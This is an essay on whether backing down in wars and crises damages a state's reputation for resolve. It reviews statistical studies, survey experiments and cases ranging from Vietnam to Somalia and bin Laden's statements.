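In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) studied who is challenged after backing down, using a standard list of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. The list includes threats to use force, displays of force and border violations as well as actual fighting. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other.

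In the study, a state had a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. Its score was 1 in the year after it yielded, 0.9 the year after that, and so on down to 0 after a decade, on the assumption that past conduct predicts current behavior less well as it ages. A state had a good reputation if it had used force and won, and that score declined in the same way.

The model controlled for the two states' relative and combined power, whether they were democracies, whether they were allies, and whether either was a major power. It also controlled for whether they were close together, meaning that they shared a border or had no more than 150 miles of water between them.

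Some states are involved in more disputes than others, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. The two could therefore go together without one causing the other. Without a control for this, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for ten years. With a further control for the number of disputes each state had been in over the previous decade, it was a little over twice as likely, so some of the original effect was spurious but most of it remained.

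| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than fifteen times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

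The 60% figure matters most for the credibility argument, which concerns what other governments learn by watching. Excluding the state that had won the concession shrank the effect by nearly half, so much of the extra danger comes from the original opponent, which may simply want more of what it just obtained. But states that had no part in the dispute also became more likely to challenge the state that had backed down. This is evidence for the second and third of the four steps, in which observers apply what they have seen to other disputes and act on it.

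The results for territory suggest that observers do this selectively. Yielding over territory was followed by a very large rise in territorial challenges, but yielding over other issues had a far smaller effect on them that was not statistically significant. A government therefore has much more reason to expect challenges to its territory after giving up a border district than after making a concession over trade or a foreign government's policies.

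States whose leader had yielded and then left office faced about the same risk of being challenged as those whose leader was still in power. Gorbachev told the Politburo that it could blame its predecessors for Afghanistan, but this evidence suggests that successors can't count on observers to distinguish them from the leader who yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say more research is needed to determine whether reputations belong to leaders or to states.

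The main result was also much the same with a different list of crises, and when states were scored by weighing recent concessions against recent victories. It held when each pair of states was compared only with itself in other years. The result therefore can't be explained by permanent differences between pairs, such as an old grudge or an awkward border.

A temporary weakness can lead a state to back down and also invite a later challenge. A country whose army mutinies in the spring might yield to one neighbour in the summer because it can't fight, and be attacked by another the next year for the same reason. In a statistical analysis, the attack would look like a result of the concession, although the mutiny caused both. An index of population, industry and military strength would probably miss a mutiny. Statistical controls make this kind of explanation less likely, but no study of past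 disputes can exclude it entirely.

### How much is twice as likely?

These figures are relative risks, which compare one chance with another. A government also needs to know the absolute risk, the chance itself, because a tiny chance is still small when it doubles.

Suppose a quiet country faces a challenge from states outside its earlier disputes once in fifty years on average, or 0.02 times a year. If yielding raises that rate by 60%, the country can expect 0.032 challenges in the following year, an increase of 0.012. The effect fades over a decade, and if the extra risk falls in line with the score, the ten-year total is 5.5 times the first year's increase, or 0.066 challenges. The country would have to yield about fifteen times to bring on one extra challenge.

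If outsiders challenge a great power once every two years, the same 60% rise after a concession means 0.3 extra challenges in the first year and about 1.65 over ten years. That is twenty-five times as many extra challenges as in the previous example. This supports Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view that states with commitments in many regions have the most reason to protect their reputations.

The same caution applies to the fifteenfold figure. If a country has a one-in-5,000 chance of facing a territorial challenge from a particular state this year, multiplying that by fifteen gives 3 in 1,000. A challenge would still be unlikely, though a country with several hostile neighbours would have a much higher chance to begin with.

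These starting rates are invented, and the calculation counts a border violation and an invasion as one challenge each. To compare the extra challenges with the losses in a war, a government would have to multiply their number by the harm a typical one does. The count may also miss part of the damage. In theory, states that would have challenged the country anyway will demand more from it once it has yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not test this, because nobody can observe what those states would have demanded otherwise.

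They compare the effect with that of democracy, which many political scientists regard as an important influence on peace. Yielding raised the chance of a challenge slightly more than going from a pair of full democracies to a pair with one full autocracy did. Many measures of power and geography had larger effects. The effect of being neighbours was so much larger that they left it off the graph comparing the others.

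### Whether the study measures reputation

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation. Their data record how a state's disputes ended, not what other governments believed about its resolve. She argued that inferring those beliefs from the outcomes requires assuming that all governments draw the same lesson from a dispute and apply it in the same way years later. In her view, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had shown only that states good at winning disputes are less likely to end up in new ones.

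She is right that the study did not measure anyone's beliefs. This matters most for victories, because a state that has just won a war may deter others by its strength, whatever they think of its resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo concede that a victory could create a reputation for strength or for resolve. Her objection is weaker for their main measure, which counts states that gave way without using force and so had no chance to show how well they could fight.

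Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that the pattern is what one would expect if reputation matters. They point out that yielding has its largest effect on the opponent that benefited and a smaller one on onlookers, and that the effect is stronger when the new dispute resembles the old. If states that yielded were just weak, their concessions over other matters should also invite many more territorial challenges. A sceptic could reply that a country with one contested border often has others, so territorial disputes come in groups. This probably explains part of the fifteenfold rise.

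Governments also don't all have to draw the same lesson from a concession. An average effect can appear even if half of them ignore it, provided that enough of the others treat it as an invitation to make a challenge. Pfundstein Chamberlain went too far when she called the findings invalid in *The Credibility Myth Revisited*. States that yield do face more challenges, and she has cast doubt only on the explanation.

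Her own evidence came from American threats meant to make other states change their behaviour. She found that the United States carried out every such threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet after the Cold War its threats failed more often than not. She concluded that a record of taking action isn't enough, because weak states believe the United States will start a war but doubt that it will bear heavy losses in one. This is plausible, and Saddam Hussein's reasoning supports it, but Fearon's selection problem affects her evidence too. A government that would give in to a believable American threat may do so before there is a crisis, leaving mainly stubborn governments in her sample.

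Pfundstein Chamberlain divides resolve into a willingness to start military action, a willingness to bear the losses it brings and a willingness to use violence against the opponent. In Libya in 2011, the United States readily started bombing but was not prepared to bear much greater losses or use much more violence. Yielding without a fight mostly shows how willing a state is to start military action, whereas leaving a long war shows more about the losses it will bear or the violence it will use. The main statistical measure was not designed to detect these last two kinds of willingness.

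### Learning from other people's disputes

Other researchers have asked whether states learn from disputes they took no part in. In *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, Crescenzi (2007) modeled how governments process such information and used the model to study when pairs of states come into conflict. Sartori counts his results among those consistent with the theory that states look for clues in each other's records. She adds that the effects appear mostly in disputes linked in some way to the earlier one.

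But Crescenzi studied reputations for hostility, which make war more likely. A state that fights to look resolute may also come to look aggressive. Huth's result for bullying suggests a similar danger. A government that stays in a failing war for its reputation can't be sure that observers will form the opinion it wants.

Barbara Walter's work on separatists is closer to the chain-store model. A government with several restive minorities faces a series of potential challengers who want much the same thing and can watch how it treats the others. Walter found that governments that made concessions to one group were more likely to be challenged by others than governments that held firm. Her finding largely fits Schelling's argument about credibility.

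However, these conditions are unusually favourable to finding a reputation effect, because the same government is defending the same kind of stake, its own territory, against groups inside its borders. A state that leaves a war in a distant country gives up something quite different. Walter's finding gives a government fighting one of several secessionist movements reason to worry about backing down, but it gives much less support to an American president's fear that a retreat in Asia will lead to a challenge in Berlin.

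### States that fought and lost

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used yielding without force and winning by force as their signs of resolve because observers would find these outcomes hard to misread. They deliberately did not treat a lost war as a sign of low resolve. A state that fights and loses might look weak, but it might also look resolute, especially if its enemy was strong or it held out for a long time. Their example is Egypt, which lost the 1973 war with Israel militarily but gained politically, because its army did better than in 1967 and its decision to attack a stronger enemy showed resolve.

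This was a sensible way to test whether reputation matters at all, but the best-known result does not describe a government leaving a failing war. A state that has fought a war has used force, so under the main measure it gets no bad reputation for that war, even if it withdraws without achieving any of its aims. A politician who cites the doubled risk as a reason to stay in a war is applying a finding about states that never fought to a state that has been fighting for years.

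Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also report a finding by Joseph Grieco that bears more directly on defeat. States that had failed to use force in a past crisis were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, as the credibility argument predicts, but states that had suffered a defeat were less likely to. This suggests that giving way and losing affect an opponent's beliefs differently.

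One explanation for Grieco's finding is that the defeated state had at least shown it would resist. Another is that the winner had already got what it wanted. After North Vietnam took Saigon, it had no further reason to fight the United States, whatever it thought of American resolve. The finding fits both explanations, and because it concerns the same opponent, it doesn't show what onlookers conclude.

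A state's defeat can encourage others to attack it. China beat India in a border war in 1962, and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in 1965 partly because it believed India would be unable or unwilling to defend the territory. If Pakistan doubted India's army more than its will, this was the kind of damage Ball feared, and fighting on in a losing war would not have prevented it.

A direct test would start with wars that the officials running them thought were failing. It would compare states that left with similar states that stayed, and count the later challenges each group faced from governments outside the war. There are few such wars, and governments don't choose at random when to leave them. They may leave early when they expect few consequences and stay longer when they expect serious ones. If they judge this correctly, early exits will look harmless in the statistics partly because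 governments avoided the dangerous ones. Fearon's point about challengers applies here to the states that withdraw.

### Challenges to a state still at war

The usual comparison also leaves out the challenges that a state invites by staying in a war. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) examined when weaker states challenge a hegemon, the dominant power of its time. Dissatisfied weaker states were more likely to do so while the hegemon was busy with earlier military commitments, especially a war. The paper's explanation is that war distracts the hegemon and drains its capabilities and resolve, giving others an opportunity.

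This fits Treisman's argument that fighting one enemy uses up the resources needed to deter the next. It also changes the earlier decision rule, which counted challenges after an exit but not those during another year of fighting. If staying raises the chance of a challenge by as much as leaving does, reputation gives a government no reason to stay, even if every observer thinks less of it for leaving.

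The finding means that a government can't estimate the benefit of staying in a war by looking only at what happens to states that back down. It doesn't mean that any particular war is attracting more challengers than a withdrawal would. The extra risk during a war may also continue after the troops leave, because an exhausted army takes time to recover.

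## Experiments and surveys on observers and on leaders

Experiments can test directly what people conclude about a state that has backed down. Researchers give hundreds of people a story about a crisis, vary one detail, such as whether a country backed down last time, and compare the answers. A hidden weakness, like the mutiny in the earlier example, can't explain the difference, because researchers assign the versions at random. But the participants are judging a page of text, and they lose nothing if they judge it badly.

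### How much past conduct counts

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested several theories of resolve with a conjoint experiment. They described pairs of countries in a dispute to a sample of American adults, who judged which country was more likely to stand firm. The descriptions varied at random in features such as military power, the stakes, the form of government, current signals like threats and troop movements, and conduct in earlier disputes. This design measures how much each feature affects people's judgement when they can also see the others.

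Participants gave considerable weight to capabilities, stakes, current signals and past conduct. This counts against Press's view that leaders judge threats by power and interests and ignore past conduct. Participants knew how strong each country was and how much it had at stake, and its past conduct still affected their answers. But because power and stakes also mattered, a strong country that has given up a hopeless war may still look resolute in a later dispute over something it plainly needs.

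Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo also surveyed Israeli politicians, who read signals the same way as the American public and likewise thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. This gives some support to using ordinary people as stand-ins for officials in research, although it isn't direct evidence that politicians give past conduct the same weight as the public does.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), measured how much a country's record affects what people expect of it. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Half read that Country A had stood firm in its last two disputes, and half that it had backed down. Participants then estimated the chance that Country A would back down this time.

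In February 2015 they ran a second experiment with a more realistic story, based on a war game at the Brookings Institution. In the story, Iran had left nuclear talks and blamed the United States for covert attacks, including a bombing at a nuclear facility. Iranian-backed terrorists had then killed American tourists and nuclear scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Participants judged whether Iran would back down.

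| | Country A | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after standing firm before | 80% | 66% |
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after backing down before | 35% | 32% |
| Extra effect of the record if the same leader is in office but has little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| The same, if the leader has great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

These effects are large. In the first experiment, the record had about the same effect whether Country A was stronger than its opponent, weaker or equally strong.

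However, the design made the record easy to notice. The researchers promised participants a bonus for remembering the details and summarised the main facts just before asking for an estimate. The other side's last two disputes took up a quarter of that summary. An official in a real crisis has hundreds of other facts to consider and gets no such summary. The effect was also smaller in the Iran story, where participants had more information.

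The earlier disputes in the first experiment were with the same opponent, Country B. The result is therefore strong evidence about repeat opponents, whom most scholars already expected to remember, but weaker evidence about onlookers. A test of Johnson's fear would have told participants how Country A behaved towards Country C, in another region and over a different issue.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is damage from backing down, because every participant read either that the country had stood firm or that it had backed down. If people told nothing about its record would have put Country A's chance of standing firm at 35%, backing down did no harm and the whole gap is credit for firmness. If they would have said 80%, the whole gap is blame for backing down. Mercer's theory predicts that an adversary can gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm but not a reputation for weakness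 by yielding, and the Iran experiment can't refute that prediction. A government deciding whether to leave a failing war needs to know whether leaving would damage its reputation or only forgo credit for firmness, because that credit is no use to it if it expects to leave next year anyway.

### Leaders and countries

Robert Jervis asked in 1982 whether other governments that see one president act boldly will expect the same of his successors. The answer matters to a government in a failing war. If the reputation belongs to the leader, the country can replace him, leave the war and recover its standing, but damage to the country's own reputation will remain after he leaves office.

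Renshon and colleagues found that most of a reputation for resolve stayed with the country when its leader changed. A record of standing firm under a different leader still raised the estimate of Country A's resolve by about 35 points. The change of leader removed roughly a third of the effect. It removed more when the leader had complete control of foreign policy, as one would expect if observers try to work out who made the decision. But leaders with very little influence also got some personal credit or blame.

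This partly agrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that states which had yielded faced about the same risk of a challenge after a change of leader. A fall of a third would be hard to detect in data on events as rare as international disputes. Rivals may also be more likely to test new leaders, as Scott Wolford has argued, and the extra tests could cancel out the benefit of changing leaders.

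Danielle Lupton (2021) argues in *Reputation for Resolve* that new leaders acquire reputations of their own, separate from those of their predecessors and their countries. In her experiments, participants followed a foreign leader through several stages of a dispute and chose what information to open. According to *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, a chapter of the book, participants' early impressions of the leader's resolve strongly influenced their later ones. Another chapter, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, reports that the country's reputation and its interest in the dispute were the only features of the situation that consistently affected how people judged a new leader. The leader's own words and actions mattered more than the country's reputation did.

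These results can be reconciled because participants had different information about the new leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth varied whether the leader had changed but gave no record for the new one, so participants had little except the country's past to judge him by. Lupton's participants could find out what the new leader had said and done. Observers may rely on a country's record until they can judge its new leader by his own words and actions.

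In separate statistical work, Lupton found that leaders who responded firmly to crises were less likely to face aggression later. She describes this work in a discussion of her book (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 14-12*). The country's record had a similar effect, but it was weaker and faded sooner. These results conflict with the finding that a change of leader made no difference. Lupton's study examined firm responses to crises and the other examined yielding without force, which may partly explain the conflict, but nobody has settled the matter.

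Lupton also used Soviet documents to study how Nikita Khrushchev judged two American presidents. Khrushchev soon came to see Dwight Eisenhower as resolute. John F. Kennedy talked tough about Berlin but did little to back it up, and he hesitated during the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Khrushchev came to think him irresolute and kept that opinion until around the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He doesn't seem to have judged Kennedy by his party or assumed he would be like Eisenhower.

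This case is harder for the sceptics to answer than any questionnaire, because Khrushchev was the kind of observer American presidents worried about. It remains unclear whether his opinion changed what he did. Kathleen Powers, a reviewer in the discussion, points out that leaders can use an adversary's apparent resolve to explain a decision they made for other reasons. She also suggests that Khrushchev may have noticed mainly what confirmed his existing view, since he took Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan seriously but seemed to ignore the president's less resolute conduct elsewhere.

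Powers found signs of the same selective attention in Lupton's first experiment. Nearly 87% of participants opened the information about the leader's statements at the first stage, but only 60% looked at his behaviour at the second stage and 45% at the third. The measured effects of later behaviour therefore apply to the participants who looked at it. If foreign officials overlook such information as often, many of them will keep their existing opinion of a country, good or bad, after it leaves a war.

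A government in a failing war has usually promised many times to see it through, so it matters whether broken promises make a retreat more damaging. Brian Blankenship, another reviewer, notes that in Lupton's experiment, leaders who talked tough and then backed down still seemed more resolute than leaders who had sounded irresolute from the start. Khrushchev's view of Kennedy, however, suggests that tough talk did harm once Kennedy failed to act on it. Blankenship thinks that a bluff may damage a reputation for honesty rather than one for resolve. Lupton replies that Kennedy acquired a reputation for lacking resolve and another for lacking credibility, and that Khrushchev distinguished between the two.

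### When fighting on looks weak

Most of these studies compare standing firm with backing down and treat fighting as the firm choice. In *Dovish Reputation Theory*, Joshua Schwartz examines what happens when the fighting goes badly and people at home turn against it. He ran survey experiments on the general public and on members of the British Parliament, analysed party manifestos and past disputes, and studied the First World War and the First Iraq War.

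Schwartz found that backing down hurts a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting can hurt it too, if signs of war-weariness appear. Observers who see a public tired of one war may conclude that the country will avoid the next. This damage can equal or exceed the benefit of not backing down.

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, which summarizes research for general readers, lists the conditions in which Schwartz expects war-weariness: a war for regime change rather than just to restrain another country's aggression, few direct security interests, a high human and financial toll, and defeat. A failing war meets at least one of these conditions almost by definition, and often several. *In Practice* mentions the recent conflict with Iran but says it is too early to judge the consequences.

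Schwartz's result changes the earlier decision rule because war-weariness can make *D2* larger than *D1*. The best argument for delay assumed that *D2* would be smaller because a later exit would do less harm than an early one. In the earlier example, the state has a one-in-ten chance of a success worth 10, a later challenge could bring a loss of 50, and leaving now raises the chance of that challenge by 0.2. If another tiring year raises that increase to 0.25, the expected benefit of staying is 1 + (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.25) × 50, or −0.25, so staying would be a mistake even if the year's fighting did no harm.

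The 0.25 is invented, and a real figure can't be taken from Schwartz's finding. He compared the harm from war-weariness with the benefit of not backing down, not an exit this year with an exit next year. Existing war-weariness will also do its damage whether or not the government leaves, so only the war-weariness that more fighting would add counts against staying.

The study is more useful than one on the public alone because it includes members of Parliament, some of whom may help decide on wars. But they were answering a questionnaire, whereas officials in office have intelligence reports, colleagues to argue with and days to think. Any of these might make a country's past conduct count for less than it does in a short scenario. Past conduct might also count for more, because an official who has dealt with another country for ten years remembers how it behaved without being reminded.

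### What voters fear for their country's name

When a president says that leaving a war would ruin the country's reputation, some citizens agree and others think the war itself is ruining it. Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer studied this disagreement in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, using survey experiments and computer analysis of text. They found that hawks, who favour the use of force, worry that their country will look inconsistent, while doves care equally about its reputation but worry that it will look belligerent and too ready to intervene.

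Hawks and doves can therefore agree on the facts of a withdrawal but disagree about its effect on their country's reputation. Hawks see a broken commitment, while doves see an end to conduct that made the country look like a bully. A president who says he must stay in a war because the public cares about reputation is right that it cares, but only hawks share his view of what protects it. The study doesn't show which group is right about foreign opinion, because it surveyed citizens about their own country.

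Presidents may have a reason to side with the hawks anyway. Friedman (2022) argues in *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images* that hawkish positions make a candidate look like a strong leader, which can benefit the candidate even when voters dislike the positions themselves. He supports this with a survey experiment and archival evidence that presidential candidates have used unpopular policies this way. A president could thus know from his polls that most voters want a war to end and still expect to look like a weaker leader if he ends it.

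Friedman's trade-off must have a limit, because a tough campaign position does voters no immediate harm, while a war keeps killing people and raising prices. By November 2026 Vance was blaming the war with Iran for his party's defeat, so whatever Trump had gained by looking strong was evidently not enough to save the party's majorities.

The penalty for withdrawing also depends on which leader withdraws and how he explains it. According to Renshon and colleagues' summary of her work, Sarah Croco (2011) found that voters punish leaders responsible for a war that ends badly but spare those who were not in charge when it began. In a survey experiment reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that Americans were more forgiving of a president who backed down if he said that new information had changed his mind. The experiment concerned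 a threat rather than a war, but a failing war also produces plenty of new information that a leader could cite.

Croco's finding implies that the best time for a newly elected leader to leave an inherited war, in domestic terms, is at the start, before it becomes his own. But if Lupton is right, that is also when observers abroad form a lasting impression of him. Nixon faced this choice in 1969. He could have blamed the war on Johnson and left, but then a retreat would have been the first major thing he showed the foreign governments he was so worried about. By the time of the Cambodia speech, he had made the war his own and taken on much of the domestic risk he might have avoided.

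### Leaders who watch their audience

Some leaders care much more than others about looking resolute. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) attributes the difference to self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how others will see it. The psychologist Mark Snyder devised a questionnaire to measure this habit in the 1970s. High scorers agree, for example, that they would make good actors, or that they behave like different people in different company. Low scorers say they act much the same wherever they are.

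Yarhi-Milo claims that high self-monitors are more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve. Being a high self-monitor differs from being a hawk. A hawk who is a low self-monitor may go to war because he thinks force works, caring little how it affects his image, while a dove may dislike force but still use it to avoid looking weak if he is a high self-monitor.

She first tested the claim on ordinary people, in survey experiments in more than one country that measured both self-monitoring and attitudes to force. High self-monitors were more willing to fight for reputation. She then asked presidential historians to answer the questionnaire on the presidents' behalf, and compared the scores with how the presidents had behaved in military disputes. Finally, she studied three presidents closely, classing Jimmy Carter as a dove and a low self-monitor, Ronald Reagan as a hawk and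 a high self-monitor, and Bill Clinton as a dove and a high self-monitor.

Carter and Clinton make the most useful comparison because both were doves. In 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to demonstrate American resolve by sending an aircraft carrier towards the Horn of Africa, where the Soviet Union and Cuba were helping Ethiopia fight Somalia. Carter declined. In October 1993, after eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Clinton announced that he would withdraw American troops from Somalia, but only after sending reinforcements and waiting almost six months. He told the public that leaving at once would damage American credibility.

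Clinton's decision is a small version of McNaughton's "good doctor" plan, in which a government fights a little longer so that its exit looks better. Osama bin Laden still cited the withdrawal from Somalia as proof of American weakness in his 1996 declaration of war on the United States.

The historians who scored the presidents knew which ones had used force to look strong, and may have rated them as high self-monitors partly for that reason. If so, the scores would describe the behaviour they are supposed to predict. There have also been few presidents since 1945, and they faced very different crises. Yarhi-Milo's case studies help because they examine what each president said while he was deciding. They cover only three presidents, however, so they can illustrate the theory but can't measure how strong the tendency is.

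A leader with a high self-monitoring score won't necessarily stay in a losing fight either. Reagan withdrew the marines from Lebanon in February 1984, four months after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. A leader who adjusts to his audience may also have more than one audience. If foreign governments seem to want firmness and voters want the troops home, self-monitoring alone doesn't determine which of them he will try to please.

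### Fighting again to repair an image

A leader who has backed down can try to restore his reputation by being tough somewhere else. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that states that had backed down were more likely to start later disputes. This differs from the effect Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured, because here the state that backed down starts the dispute. These states may have been trying to repair their reputations, but they may instead have wanted to get back what they had given up.

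Gerald Ford's response to the seizure of the *Mayaguez* is the usual example. Cambodian communist forces captured the American merchant ship on 12 May 1975, less than two weeks after Saigon fell. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, pressed for a forceful response so that other governments would not think the United States had lost its will. On 15 May Ford sent marines to attack the island of Koh Tang, where he believed the Cambodians were holding the crew, and ordered air strikes on the mainland. The crew of about forty were not on the island, and the Cambodians released them that day. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand during the preparations. Ford's approval rating rose by about eleven points.

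More Americans died than there were sailors to rescue, which suggests that Ford and Kissinger were not acting only to save the crew, although they did not know in advance how many would die. They also remembered the *Pueblo*, a Navy ship whose crew North Korea had held for eleven months in 1968. Even a president with no worries about Vietnam might have acted quickly to prevent another long captivity.

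The operation helped Ford at home, but it is doubtful that it repaired the American reputation for resolve abroad. If Hopf was right that Soviet leaders had not seen the loss of Vietnam as a sign of weakness, Ford had no damage to repair with the observers who mattered most.

Image repair complicates the case for leaving a failing war, because a leader who withdraws may then enter a needless fight to repair his image, which is worse than withdrawing alone. A supporter of staying could count that fight among the harms of leaving. However, the fight would come from the leader's own fear for his image, not from foreign observers, and he can choose not to fight.

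### The cult of reputation

In 1977 Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing reported "massive evidence", as Renshon and colleagues quote them, that leaders think others judge their resolve by their past behaviour. They found little evidence that leaders judge an opponent's resolve that way. Shiping Tang called the leaders' belief about how others judge them the "cult of reputation". He argues that leaders fight for a reputation that other governments never assign, and keep doing so because they share the belief and seldom test it.

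The experiments count against the strongest form of this claim. People who read about a country's record use it to predict what the country will do, even when they know its power and its stakes. Leaders who expect others to reason this way are therefore right about at least some people. Kennedy is a counterexample among real leaders. Lupton concludes that he was right to think the Bay of Pigs had damaged his reputation with Khrushchev. He mistakenly believed he could repair it by talking firmly about Berlin at their Vienna summit two months later, but Khrushchev took what he said there as further evidence of weakness.

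Tang could answer that most of the participants were members of the public, who have no intelligence service to assess an adversary's forces, and that officials with better information have less need to judge resolve from past behavior. That would fit what Press found in the Berlin crises, where American officials worried about their own record while largely ignoring the Soviet one. A direct test would ask the same officials how far a retreat by their own country would lower its standing with an adversary, and how far the same retreat by the adversary would lower their own estimate of its resolve. If the first answer were consistently much larger than the second, the difference would measure the cult of reputation.

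Some leaders who fight for reputation could still be acting rationally even if the difference were large. If voters take hawkish positions as a sign of strength, as Friedman argues, a politician may do better by repeating that the country's reputation is at stake than by questioning that claim. The belief can then survive for domestic reasons even if foreign governments care little.

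## What followed when states did withdraw

A few days after Saigon fell on 30 April 1975, Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lamented that the end in Vietnam was "impairing our reputation for reliability, weakening our alliances", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Exiting Afghanistan Will Improve America's Global Standing in the Long Run*. American politicians made similar predictions when Kabul fell in 2021. Later events test such predictions imperfectly, because trouble that follows a withdrawal might have happened anyway.

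### South Vietnam's neighbours

Communist forces took all of Indochina in 1975, as Eisenhower had feared in 1954. The Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh, the Cambodian capital, on 17 April, North Vietnamese troops took Saigon on 30 April, and the communist Pathet Lao abolished the Laotian monarchy in December. Communist forces did not take power in any of the countries he thought might follow, from Burma to Indonesia.

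The domino theory was therefore right only about Cambodia and Laos, both on South Vietnam's border. Even there, the fall of Saigon can't have been the main cause of the communist victories. Cambodia's government collapsed before South Vietnam's did, and all three governments were losing to communist armies that North Vietnam had supplied or fought beside for years, while the American Congress was cutting aid to the region. Cambodian soldiers may well have lost morale as American support declined, but they could see their own supplies shrinking and didn't need to infer anything from American conduct elsewhere.

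Thailand did move away from the United States. In the summer of 1975 it opened diplomatic relations with China, as did the Philippines. It also asked the Americans to remove their forces, which left in 1976. In 1964 the CIA had forecast that Thailand would shift towards neutrality. The shift was mild, since Thailand stayed non-communist and kept its security ties with Washington, and Nixon himself had gone to Beijing in 1972.

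Eisenhower had also assumed that the communist powers would act together. Vietnam invaded communist Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later. Thailand then had China's support against Vietnam, which had been expected to bring Thailand under communist rule.

Defenders of the Vietnam War have a good reply. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, argued for many years that American troops gave the rest of Southeast Asia time to grow richer and better governed. In early 1965 Indonesia had one of the largest communist parties in the world, and by the end of 1966 its army had destroyed the party and killed hundreds of thousands of people. On this view, the region was vulnerable to communist takeover in 1965 but much less so by 1975, so the outcome shows only that it was safe to leave after ten years.

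Nobody can rule this out, although the Indonesian army had its own reasons to attack the communists and might have done so even with no Americans in Vietnam. If Lee was right, the war protected the region by giving governments time, whatever anyone thought of American resolve. By his argument, the reason to stay also weakens as the neighbours get stronger.

Events in Europe went against Taylor's prediction about alliances. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel studied allied governments' statements and declassified documents from the period. They wrote on the political science website Good Authority that European allies had feared the United States was squandering its strength in Vietnam. During the war, the allies built up their own forces, and West Germany began reaching out to the Soviet Union. They were pleased when the Americans left. The war doesn't fully explain West Germany's outreach,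 because the country had strong reasons of its own to seek better relations with Moscow, which controlled the other half of Germany.

### Soviet and Cuban moves in Africa

The better evidence for Taylor's view comes from Africa. Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and its new government gave up the country's colonies. In Angola, three movements fought for control. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported one of them, the MPLA, while the United States, Zaire and South Africa supported its rivals. Cuban combat troops arrived in large numbers from November 1975, about six months after Saigon fell, and helped the MPLA win. In 1977 and 1978, Cuban troops and Soviet weapons also helped Ethiopia defeat a Somali invasion.

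The Soviet Union had seldom supported combat operations on that scale so far from home. In December 1975 the US Senate voted to cut off covert aid to the MPLA's rivals, and many senators said they feared another Vietnam. Someone who believes the credibility argument can reasonably argue from the timing that Soviet and Cuban leaders thought the United States had lost its resolve and took advantage.

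But Portugal's collapse would have created the opening in Angola whatever happened in Saigon. Cuba had also sent soldiers to Africa in the 1960s, while the United States was building up its forces in Vietnam. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in the Cuban archives, argues in *Conflicting Missions* (2002) that Fidel Castro sent his troops in November 1975 without asking Moscow, because a South African column was advancing on the Angolan capital. In Ethiopia, the Soviet Union and Cuba were defending a country against invasion, and Washington was reluctant to help the invader.

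Soviet opinion was also mixed. *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021), an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, says that after Vietnam, not all Soviet officials thought American credibility was shattered or that the United States would abandon its core interests. Hopf's finding that they drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia does not rule out an effect in Angola, another poor and distant country in civil war.

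The Senate vote shows how easily one can confuse a bad reputation with a real loss of resolve. After Vietnam, Americans really were less willing to fight in places like Angola, and Moscow could learn this from the vote without inferring anything from the fall of Saigon. The long war had caused this unwillingness, so several more years of fighting would probably have increased it.

### What bin Laden learned from Beirut and Mogadishu

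Osama bin Laden provides the best evidence for the credibility argument, because he said publicly that American withdrawals had shown weakness and then attacked the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, his August 1996 declaration praised the 1983 bombing of American servicemen in Beirut, a 1992 bombing in Aden and the 1993 battle in Somalia, after which the Americans had left "carrying disappointment, humiliation, defeat and your dead with you". He told ABC in 1998 that the United States had "rushed out of Somalia in shame and disgrace".

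These statements might have been mere propaganda. He needed to persuade recruits that they could defeat a superpower, so he had reason to call the Americans cowards whether or not he believed it. The 9/11 Commission describes how he presented himself and his allies as the victors over the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

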